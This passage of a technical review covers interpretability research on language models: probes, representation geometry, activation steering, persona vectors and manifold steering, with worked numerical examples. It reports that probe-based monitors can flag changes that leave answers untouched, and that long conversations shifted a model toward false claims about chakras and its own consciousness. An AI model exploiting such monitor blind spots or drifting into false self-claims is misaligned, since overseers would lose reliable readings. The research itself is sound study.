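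Sharma and colleagues found in other interventions that the nesting information helps direct attention to the right bracket, so it would be too strong to conclude that this information is unused. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) also shows why removing a probe's direction can be uninformative. Suppose a hidden state stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If the later layers use the second coordinate, the output doesn't change, even though the model still depends on $y$.

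Jiang found that retrained probes almost always recovered their accuracy after one direction was removed. He then kept removing directions, up to 256, from two small pretrained models fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. On average, one model lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and the other lost 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Removing a single direction had suggested that the models didn't need the information about whether the number of ones was odd.

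In larger models too, a probe may rely on different information than the model does. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states down into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by their importance to the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6% and mainly changed the probe's reading. A monitor based on such a probe could raise an alarm about a change that doesn't affect the model's answer.

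The size of the gap varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's category can be read from hidden states, and whether the directions found can control the words a model predicts. Two Llama models did fairly well on both tests, while Qwen3 14B often did reasonably well on the first and poorly on the second.

Hidden states can also affect a model's answer when probes can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, even though probes could read little about the count from those states. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but replacing the states did not change the answer.

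### Simple features take up more of the variance

A probe can also easily decode a property that accounts for very little of the geometry. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a probe could decode phonetic information from the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, but that this information barely helped to reconstruct the hidden states. Similarity analysis can almost entirely miss such a property, just as it missed the neurons that determined the output in the XOR example.

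*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studied this problem in networks trained on a fully controlled task. The input was 32 binary digits. One output had to copy a single digit (the easy feature), and the other had to report whether the sum of four different digits was odd (the hard feature). The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

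An example with a two-number hidden state shows how this distorts a similarity analysis. Let $e$ and $h$ be the easy and hard features, each +1 or −1, and let the hidden state be $(3e,\,h)$. The output weights are 1 for the first number and 3 for the second, so both outputs are equally strong, but the easy feature accounts for 90% of the hidden state's variance. The table compares this network with two others, one whose hidden state contains only $e$ and one whose hidden state contains only $h$.

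| The two inputs differ in | Dot product, both features | Dot product, easy only | Dot product, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| The easy feature | −8 | −1 | 1 |
| Both features | −10 | −1 | −1 |

The network with both features has a correlation of 0.995 with the easy-only network and −0.41 with the hard-only network, although it computes both features equally well. If its hidden state were $(e,\,h)$, both correlations would be 0.5.

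Lampinen and colleagues found the same distortion in trained networks. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, was also misleading. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one.

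The bias has several causes. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways, as with the two families of XOR networks, so its variance may be spread over several patterns. Features also took up less variance if they were rarer in the data or, in transformers, if the model reported them later in its output. Some image networks showed the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn.

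Probes can inherit the bias toward easy features. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on a network's hidden states to predict a new label that depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. The truth probes that failed on negated statements may likewise have relied on a simpler feature, if one correlated with truth in their training data.

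The bias could also explain the correlation of 0.74 between a model's hidden states and those of other models. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, suggest that different systems may look alike mainly because they share the easiest features, whether or not these are the most important. A more optimistic possible explanation is that learning and efficient computation leave few workable representations. The noun experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

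There is no simple correction. Cosine similarity gave similar results to Euclidean distance. Ignoring variance altogether would give noise as much weight as signal, and in the network with two outputs, at most two directions of the last hidden layer can affect behaviour. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, as they did in these networks. Flipping the hard feature's output took a smaller change than flipping the easy feature's, just as flipping $h$ in the example takes a step of 2 and flipping $e$ takes a step of 6. But researchers usually choose what to intervene on using the same biased analyses, so they can confirm one cause and miss others. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that any behaviour the known features don't explain shows that something is missing.

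### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how loosely representation and computation can be related. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. A toy version with single digits keeps only the last digit of every sum. To encrypt 3 and 4, we add the secret random digits 8 and 9, which gives 1 and 3. A computer that receives only 1 and 3 adds them and gets 4. To decrypt this result, we subtract the secret digits one at a time, adding 10 whenever the answer is negative. Subtracting 8 from 4 gives 6, and subtracting 9 from 6 gives 7, the correct sum of 3 and 4.

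The encrypted digits look random to anyone without the secret digits, because each is equally likely whatever the original number was. Fully homomorphic schemes also support multiplication, so they can carry out any computation built from additions and multiplications while keeping every intermediate result encrypted.

A network that worked in this way would give correct answers while its hidden states showed no clusters, loops or concept directions for the quantities it was using. Linear probes would fail, although a suitable nonlinear decoder could recover everything. So a network can behave well without a readable geometry, and failing to find structure doesn't show that the computation has none. The example proves only that this is possible. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may lead trained networks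 to use simpler formats.

### When the path of hidden states straightens

Some researchers look for a geometric sign that a model is predicting well. One candidate is the path that the hidden states at one layer follow from token to token. If the path is straight, the last step points towards the next hidden state, which might make the next token easier to predict. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested this idea in Gemma-2-27B, mainly by measuring the angle between successive steps:

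$$c_k = \arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}, \qquad v_k = x_{k+1}-x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the hidden state of token $k$. The angle is 0 degrees on a straight path. It is about 120 degrees for unrelated points in many dimensions, because a step away from the centre tends to be followed by a step back towards it. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later layer. The angles depend on the coordinates, which stay fixed when we compare different texts at the same layers of one model.

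On passages from stories, the path straightened most in the middle layers, and much less when the researchers shuffled the words. They then placed 36 common words at random on a six-by-six grid and gave the model a list of words from a random walk on it, without showing the model the grid. As the list grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model gave higher logits to words on neighbouring squares, and the path through new test sequences became straighter. In a version where each square stood for four related words, the path also straightened for pairs of neighbouring words that had never appeared next to each other in the prompt.

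Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the logits of the neighbouring words and at 0.87 with the gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five lengths are few and anything else that rose steadily with context length would also correlate well.

The pattern did not hold when the model had to learn a task from a few worked examples, such as "Q: Latvia, A: Riga". The table shows how each part of the prompt changed as the number of examples grew.

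| Task | Part of the prompt | Straightness of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Question | Falls after the first example, then levels off |
| Capitals | The fixed "A:" between question and answer | Rises steadily |
| Capitals | Answer | No significant change |
| Riddles | Question | No significant change |
| Riddles | List of choices | Rises |
| Riddles | Answer | Falls |

The path straightened where the text repeated a fixed format, but not where the model had to produce the answer. In the riddles, straightness at the answer fell by one standard deviation between the first and eighth examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks, and that only some of these mechanisms straighten the path.

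Straightness therefore can't serve as a general score for how well a model has learned from its prompt, though it might look like one in tests on stories and grids alone. For the tasks with worked examples, such as the capitals, Hosseini and colleagues measured only correct answers. Their results show that a model can answer correctly without a straighter path, but not whether its wrong answers follow a different path. They studied one family of models and didn't intervene on the paths. They say a key challenge is to change the shape of a path without pushing the hidden states off the activation manifold.

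## Steering along a single direction

Researchers usually test whether a direction affects what a model writes by adding a steering vector, which they can make with only some example texts and an average.

### Making and adding a vector

To make a steering vector for formality, we collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in tone, such as a formal and an informal reply to the same email. We record a hidden state for each text at a chosen layer, then subtract the average for the informal texts from the average for the formal ones. With three pairs and two numbers per hidden state, the calculation might look like this:

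| Pair | Formal | Informal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Average | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). As the model generates text, we multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add the result to the hidden states at that layer. At strength 1, the hidden state (1, 0) becomes (3, 1). At strength −1, the same state becomes (−1, −1), which should make the text less formal.

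If the log-odds of formal wording rise in proportion to the steering strength, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose the log-odds of "Dear" over "Hey" are −2 without steering and rise by 2 with each unit of strength. The probability of "Dear" is then 0.12 without steering and 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98 at strengths 1, 2 and 3. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found this shape in how often a model's answers matched a persona. When the prompt contained many examples of the persona, the answers matched it nearly every time at any strength.

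Steering seems to work only while the added vector remains in the residual stream. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added 14 vectors for simple word tasks at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. If the layers in between had already converted the vector into something else, its effect would have remained after the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, from about layer 22 in a Qwen model and layer 18 in a Llama model.

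### How often steering works

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer. They made each vector from 250 questions, tested it on 500 others, and measured how far it moved the desired answer's logit relative to the other answer's.

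The average effect was positive, but steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the individual questions. This share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. The measure counts any shift, however small, so the model's answer to such a question may not have changed.

The researchers also tried seven ways of presenting the training examples. Across these formats, vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 but worked about equally well, which fits the earlier finding that very different vectors can have similar effects. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws in the same format gave nearly identical vectors, with cosines above 0.99, so too few examples can't explain the differences in direction.

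The best predictor of steering success was how closely the individual difference vectors agreed in direction. In the formality example, the three differences have cosines of 0.89, 1.00 and 0.95 with their average. The differences (6, 0), (−2, 4) and (2, −1) have the same average, but their cosines with it are 0.89, 0 and 0.60. Behaviours with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, as did behaviours whose positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering direction.

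The vector's length may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. If all the differences have length 1, the length of their average equals their average cosine with it, so scattered differences produce a shorter vector. Braun and colleagues mostly added the vector at its original length, which gives a weaker push when agreement is low. But this wouldn't explain why more questions moved the wrong way, because the length of a small push doesn't affect the direction of the change.

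These results come from one model and from single answer tokens. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored longer outputs and compared steering with written instructions. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and instructions to a Llama model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and instructions scored 88.7. Adding a single vector may strengthen a disposition the model already has, but it seems a poor way to supply the many facts needed to imitate a particular person.

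### Side effects

Steering one behaviour usually changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They found working vectors for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model, and kept the steering strength below the level at which the text broke down. Another language model then scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

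Between a third and a half of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour, showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. One pattern, ranging from long, explanatory answers with plenty of initiative to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation, but differences in length alone explained at most 19% of the effects.

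Cosine similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors, and variants of that measure, explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected the other. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict when the two effects will have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs.

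Such an asymmetry can arise because probes and steering vectors differ. Suppose the steering vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and its probe is (1, −1), while the vector for uncertainty is (1, 2) and its probe is (1, 1). Each vector raises the reading of its own probe. Adding the thoroughness vector also raises the uncertainty reading by 1, but adding the uncertainty vector lowers the thoroughness reading by 1.

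Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast side effects without steering the model. From ordinary text, they learned how a change at the steered layer affects a layer four or five layers later, then applied a probe for the other behaviour there. This gave the correct sign for 68–78% of the major side effects they flagged. The size of an effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured, not on which one they steered.

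How much steering harms fluency depends on the behaviour and the strength of the push. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed the tense and aspect of verbs, mostly with only a small rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), responses became incoherent when the push was strong enough. For all six personas in both models, this happened sooner and more abruptly when the push was towards an extreme persona than towards a neutral one. Scores for knowledge and fluency didn't predict the collapse, so standard benchmarks may miss it.

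The side effects of steering also depend on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion. With one method, the model's score on a general-knowledge test stayed within about 3 points of normal at every steering strength. Steering towards honesty with another method lowered the quality of the model's conversations.

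### An axis with sensitive and insensitive sectors

Agreement among the difference vectors helps predict which behaviours we can steer, but not how steering will affect the model's response to a particular prompt. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation in which each prompt has a central axis for a concept, surrounded by directions that make the concept easier or harder to bring out.

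For a given prompt, let $v_d$ be the step from the current hidden state to one that fluently expresses the concept. This step is the central axis. The hypothesis treats it as a sum of contributions from many concepts, which need not be at right angles to one another:

$$v_d = \sum_i v^{(i)}$$

We can split each contribution into a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles must cancel, because their sum has to lie on the axis. In three dimensions, the contributions to a step towards formality might be

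| Concept | Along the axis | Off the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Formality (the target) | 3 | (2, 0) |
| Politeness | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Length | 0 | (−1, −1) |
| Sum | 4 | (0, 0) |

A steering vector averaged over other prompts will rarely lie exactly on this prompt's axis. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) both have a cosine of 0.95 with that axis, but the off-axis part of the first points the same way as formality's, while that of the second points the opposite way. Under the hypothesis, (3, 1, 0) is in a sensitive sector, where the concept appears readily, and (3, −1, 0) is in an insensitive one, where it appears late or not at all. Real hidden states have thousands of off-axis directions, so Gao and colleagues keep only the plane spanned by the off-axis part of the target concept and the main direction of variation among the rest.

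They then argue that nobody can predict the sector from $v_d$ and the steering vector. They are right that different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same $v_d$ if there are more concepts than dimensions. But their proof then compares a mixture in which the other concepts pull less strongly off the axis than the target does with one in which they pull more strongly. Neither mixture can occur, because the off-axis parts cancel, so the target's pull and the other concepts' combined pull are always equal and opposite, as they are in the table. The proof therefore doesn't show that the sector is unpredictable, which leaves the experiments as the only evidence for that claim.

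The experiments used 100 concepts, mainly with Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. To map the surroundings of a prompt, the researchers optimised vectors of 20 different lengths to make the model produce a target sentence. They took the main direction among these vectors as the axis and used the next two to define the plane. In one example from Gao's conference slides, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (2026), a user asks for help with a crossword and the target concept is C and C++ syntax. The reply turned to data types about halfway along the axis in a sensitive sector, but programming appeared only near the end in an insensitive one.

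Across prompts, the three directions accounted for about 95% of the variation among the optimised vectors, with 79% along the axis. Part of this resulted from the setup, because every optimisation started from a multiple of the same difference vector. The average loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the target sentence, varied by 6.05 along the axis but only 0.51 around it. With random directions, these figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The sector therefore affects the loss on average, but much less than the distance along the axis does.

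Three further tests used ordinary steering vectors:

- When the researchers shrank the off-axis part, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. This is the trade-off that the hypothesis predicts.
- The effect of steering fitted a product of powers of the sine and cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the axis. However, this formula gives no effect at all for a vector exactly on the axis, although the hypothesis says that such a vector is enough.
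- Prompts with similar difference vectors did not respond at similar strengths. The correlation between similarity and the gap in strength was −0.034, which was not significant.

We would expect the near-zero correlation if the sectors were unpredictable, but also if the variation had some other cause, such as noise in sampling and judging short outputs. The test didn't compare the sectors of different prompts, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that they can't verify directly. It may explain the spread that Braun and colleagues found, but we can't use it to predict which prompts will fail.

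### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to traits of whole responses and called the resulting vectors persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model answers the same questions under instructions to either show a trait, such as humour, or avoid it. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and follow the instruction. They average the hidden states over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtract one group's average from the other's. The vector therefore represents a property of whole answers rather than a preference for one word.

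Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable trait vectors in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after only 0.22% of its pretraining. The earliest had cosine similarities of about 0.3 with the final ones, but vectors from early in training could still steer the finished chat model. The traits developed at different speeds, and the vector for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

A persona vector can also serve as a forecast. Before the model answers, we take the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt and measure how far it extends along the vector $v$:

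$$s = \frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

With the formality vector (2, 1), the state (4, 1) has a projection of 4.0 and (1, 2) has one of 1.8, so we would expect a more formal answer from (4, 1). *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool that uses such projections to help people design chatbots. It projects the hidden state at the last token of a designer's instructions onto vectors for traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy, and displays the expected personality before the first conversation. Users' expectations differed from the projections on 11 of 15 traits. This comparison doesn't show which were more accurate, because it doesn't include the chatbot's actual replies. The projections are also useful only if they predict behaviour better than reading the instructions does, since a prompt that asks for formality will usually produce both a high projection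 and a formal answer.

Projections can also track a persona during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 275 roles in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 across the models. The models' normal assistant persona lay close to the consultant end. Coding and how-to questions kept the models there, while emotional disclosures and questions about a model's own nature moved them away. Movement away from that end predicted out-of-character behaviour, and keeping the hidden states within their normal range along the axis reduced such behaviour. These projections average over the tokens of an answer, so they describe text the model is already writing.

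Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found that they could use the vectors to predict the personality changes that fine-tuning produced, and could control those changes by steering. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the average hidden state along each vector.

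Such a shift can mean two things, however. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates them by having the original model read the new responses. If $a_0(y)$ and $a_1(y)$ are the average hidden states that the original and fine-tuned models compute for a text $y$, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are their own responses, then

$$a_1(y_1)-a_0(y_0) = \big[a_0(y_1)-a_0(y_0)\big] + \big[a_1(y_1)-a_0(y_1)\big]$$

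The first bracket is the change in the text, and the second is the change in how the model represents the same text. For one fine-tuned model, the shift along the Assistant Axis was only −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed the responses, but about −0.63 when the fine-tuned model processed them. Someone who saw only the larger figure might expect the responses to have changed much more than they did.

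### Directions that change during a conversation

Even without any training, the meaning of a direction can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. Some of the training questions followed an instruction to treat the day as "opposite day" and give wrong answers, so that the probe would learn to detect truth and not just the answer the prompt called for.

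The researchers then replayed existing conversations to the model and tested the probe again. In one, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In another, an AI discusses its own consciousness. The probe still ranked correct answers to general science questions above incorrect ones, but on questions about the topic of each conversation it ranked incorrect answers higher, and their hidden states moved to the "true" side. The model's own answers changed too.

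| Questions | Correct without a conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

For consciousness, the researchers counted a denial of experience as correct. Gemma hadn't written these conversations, but a conversation it did take part in had a similar effect. When two AI characters argued about whether they were conscious, the hidden states switched back and forth depending on which character was speaking. Science-fiction stories changed the hidden states much less. This suggests the shift depends on the role the model is playing and not only on the topic. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar changes, while the 4-billion version changed little.

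The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers made a vector that pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same vector pushed its answers to questions about chakras towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, it still worked as intended. A steering vector that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The study covers few conversations. The researchers also steered at the token before the answer but applied the probe to the answer itself, so the steering results don't show whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

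Of the four kinds of claim about geometry and behaviour, the steering experiments support claims of control, but only on average and with many side effects. Persona projections support claims of reading, for the kinds of prompt and conversation on which researchers have tested them. Lampinen and colleagues show that neither kind of claim automatically extends to a new context. None of this amounts to an explanation, which would have to predict how steering changes the model's responses to new prompts. Gao and colleagues come closest to one, but they hypothesize that we can't predict those changes.

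### From one token to a whole response

A steering vector changes the probabilities of one token at a time, so its effect on a trait of the whole response, such as formality, depends on how the model continues from the tokens it has already written. Suppose every reply begins with "Dear" or "Hey", and steering raises the probability of "Dear" from 0.12 to 0.50 and has no other effect. If the model goes on to write a formal reply 95% of the time after "Dear" and 10% of the time after "Hey", the share of formal replies rises from 20% to about 52%. But if the user has already asked for a certain tone, the share might be 60% after either greeting, and the same steering would not change it.

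Brief steering can have lasting effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only the beginning of a response could still influence the format of the final answer, even after a stretch of unsteered reasoning. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, and the effect didn't fade by the end. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. *VERS* also cites earlier work in which edits at every token accumulated and made the output incoherent after a few turns. In *MetaSteer* (2026), the effect on individual words was noisy, but the overall course of the response, measured sentence by sentence, stayed fairly stable.

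We can write an exact formula for very weak steering. Let $T(y)$ be the trait score of a response $y$, and let $g_t(y)$ be the rate at which the log-probability of its $t$-th token changes with the strength $\alpha$ when the text is fixed. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[T(y)]\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[T(y)\sum_t g_t(y)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the unsteered model. The average runs over complete responses, so to use the formula we have to sample responses and score them, which is the work that a prediction from geometry was supposed to save. It also gives only the slope at zero strength, and useful steering is much stronger than that.

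Pinsker's inequality also covers stronger steering, and limits the change in the share of responses with a trait to the square root of half the total KL divergence. But the divergence adds up over the tokens. At an average of 0.01 per token, it reaches 2 after 200 tokens, and the inequality then allows a change of up to 100 percentage points.

Theories specific to steering or linear directions don't fill this gap. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theorems about linear concepts apply only to the last layer and the next token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves results about how token probabilities change with steering strength, but only for one token in a fixed context. Two other papers treat steering as a step-by-step process, but their steps are the layers of the network rather than the words of a response. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025)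 borrows from control theory, and *Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) studies an idealised limit with a continuous distribution of tokens. A theorem about whole responses would also have to describe how each sampled word changes the hidden states of all the words after it.

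## Steering along curved paths

A steering vector moves a hidden state in a straight line. If the natural states for a concept lie on a curve, that line can leave the curve. For example, the line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the weekday circle. Researchers have therefore tried steering along the curve. Their experiments are also the fullest test so far of whether the shape of the hidden states is related to the output.

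### Two curves, one for states and one for outputs

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It used sparse autoencoders to look for features that don't split into separate one-dimensional ones. A circle doesn't split this way because its two coordinates depend on each other. On a circle of radius 4, for example, a point whose first coordinate is 4 must have a second coordinate of 0. Interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for arithmetic that wraps round, such as working out that four days after Friday is Tuesday.

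Wurgaft and colleagues then studied the region between the hidden states for different days. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after layer 28 of 32. In the 64 main directions of variation, they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials that passes exactly through the average state for each answer. The curve is closed for days and months and open for letters and ages, and they treat it as the activation manifold.

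The outputs get a curve of their own, the behaviour manifold. To fit it, the researchers take the square root of every probability in an output, with all tokens that aren't possible answers combined into one. Since the squares of these numbers sum to one, every output becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points, divided by $\sqrt2$, is the Hellinger distance:

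$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\| = \sqrt{1-\textstyle\sum_y\sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}}$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If each output gives the correct day a probability of 0.69 and each neighbouring day 0.15, the distance from Friday's output to Saturday's is 0.60, to Sunday's 0.92 and to Monday's 1. With ages, nearly every pair would be at or near the maximum. Distances along a spline through the averaged outputs can exceed 1, so the researchers use those instead.

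Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between hidden states correlated less strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

The highest of these correlations are the least informative. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order in which the curve passes through the averages. Even if the hidden states for the letters had no order and were equally far apart, a curve drawn through them alphabetically would consist of nearly equal arcs. D and H would be about four arcs apart on it, as they are on the output curve, and the correlation would be close to 1. For days and months, the order came from the angle of each average in the two main directions, which is better evidence that the model has arranged them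 in a loop. But the weekday correlation also includes four interpolated points between every pair of days, so much of it compares one fitted curve with another. The straight-line correlations are a better measure of how much order the hidden states have by themselves.

### Moving the state

Since training data alone could produce this match, Wurgaft and colleagues also intervened on the model's hidden states. For up to 50 pairs of answers per task, they placed 50 points along the path between the two answers' averages. They then replaced the original hidden state with each point in turn and recorded the model's output, averaged over 16 prompts.

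The probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and so on, when steering followed the curve from Monday to Friday, but not when it followed the straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, describes predictions on the straight path that aren't days of the week.

The two-dimensional weekday model has the same pattern. We give it one more token, "the", whose logit is always 0, and again ignore the rescaling before the softmax.

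| Hidden state | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other three days | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's place on the circle | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Halfway to Thursday along the circle | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Halfway to Thursday in a straight line | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Near the centre of the circle all the logits are small, so no day stands out and "the" becomes almost nine times as likely as on the circle. Nothing in this model represents a time between Tuesday and Wednesday. The smooth change along the circle results from the softmax and from unembeddings that point towards the days' positions on it. Since layer 28 is only four layers from the end of Llama 3.1 8B, the real result may have a similar explanation.

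The researchers measure how unnatural an output $p$ is by its distance from the nearest point $q$ on the output curve, $-\log\sum_y\sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}$, and sum this distance over the 50 points of the path.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve did better by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the distances vary greatly between tasks. For weekdays, the average distance per point is 0.007 on the curve and 0.019 on the line, equivalent to moving 1.4% and 3.7% of the probability to tokens that the natural output never includes. For ages, the corresponding shares are 19% and 42%, so even the curve often produced outputs well away from the fitted ones.

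The two methods also differ in how much of the hidden state they replace, not only in the shape of the path. On the curve, the researchers replaced only the part of the state in the 64 chosen directions and left the rest unchanged. On the straight line, they replaced the entire state with a point between two averages, which erases everything else the state contained about the particular prompt. This may explain some of the difference in results, and it isn't obvious which path it favours.

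"Natural" also has a narrow meaning here. The output curve passes through mixtures of neighbouring days but not mixtures of Monday and Thursday, so an output split between those two counts as unnatural. Yet a model given the text "either Monday or Thursday" might produce that output.

### From outputs back to hidden states

The reverse test starts from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the output curve between two answers, then searched for a path of hidden states that would produce those outputs. They began with the straight line and adjusted ten control points until the outputs matched as well as possible. They call the result a pullback path. If the hidden states' curve were unrelated to behaviour, we would not expect the path to bend towards it.

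The path bent towards the activation manifold. The researchers scored how closely it followed the manifold with an $R^2$, where 1 means the path lies on the manifold. For weekdays the score was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For months it was 0.75 compared with 0.32, for letters 0.78 compared with 0.23, and for ages 0.47 compared with 0.24.

This is better evidence than the matching distances, because the search never used the activation manifold as a target. But two of the researchers' choices made a close match more likely. They restricted the search to the 32 of 64 directions along which natural hidden states vary most, so it did not recover the curve from the outputs alone. They also projected both paths onto the few directions that contain 99% of the curve's variation before scoring the result, so movement outside those directions didn't count against the match.

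As with steering vectors, many different paths could produce the same outputs for a single prompt, because an output for the weekday task has seven free numbers while each point of the path has 32 coordinates. Matching 16 prompts at once narrows the choice, but probably not by much, since a change so late in the network is likely to affect the outputs for different prompts in similar ways. A search that starts from the straight line and stops when the outputs fit will find one of these paths. To show that behaviour determines the curve, one would have to start the search from many different places, without restricting the directions, and see whether it kept returning to the same path.

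### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the three kinds of path in one framework, where each is the shortest path between two hidden states under a different measure of length.

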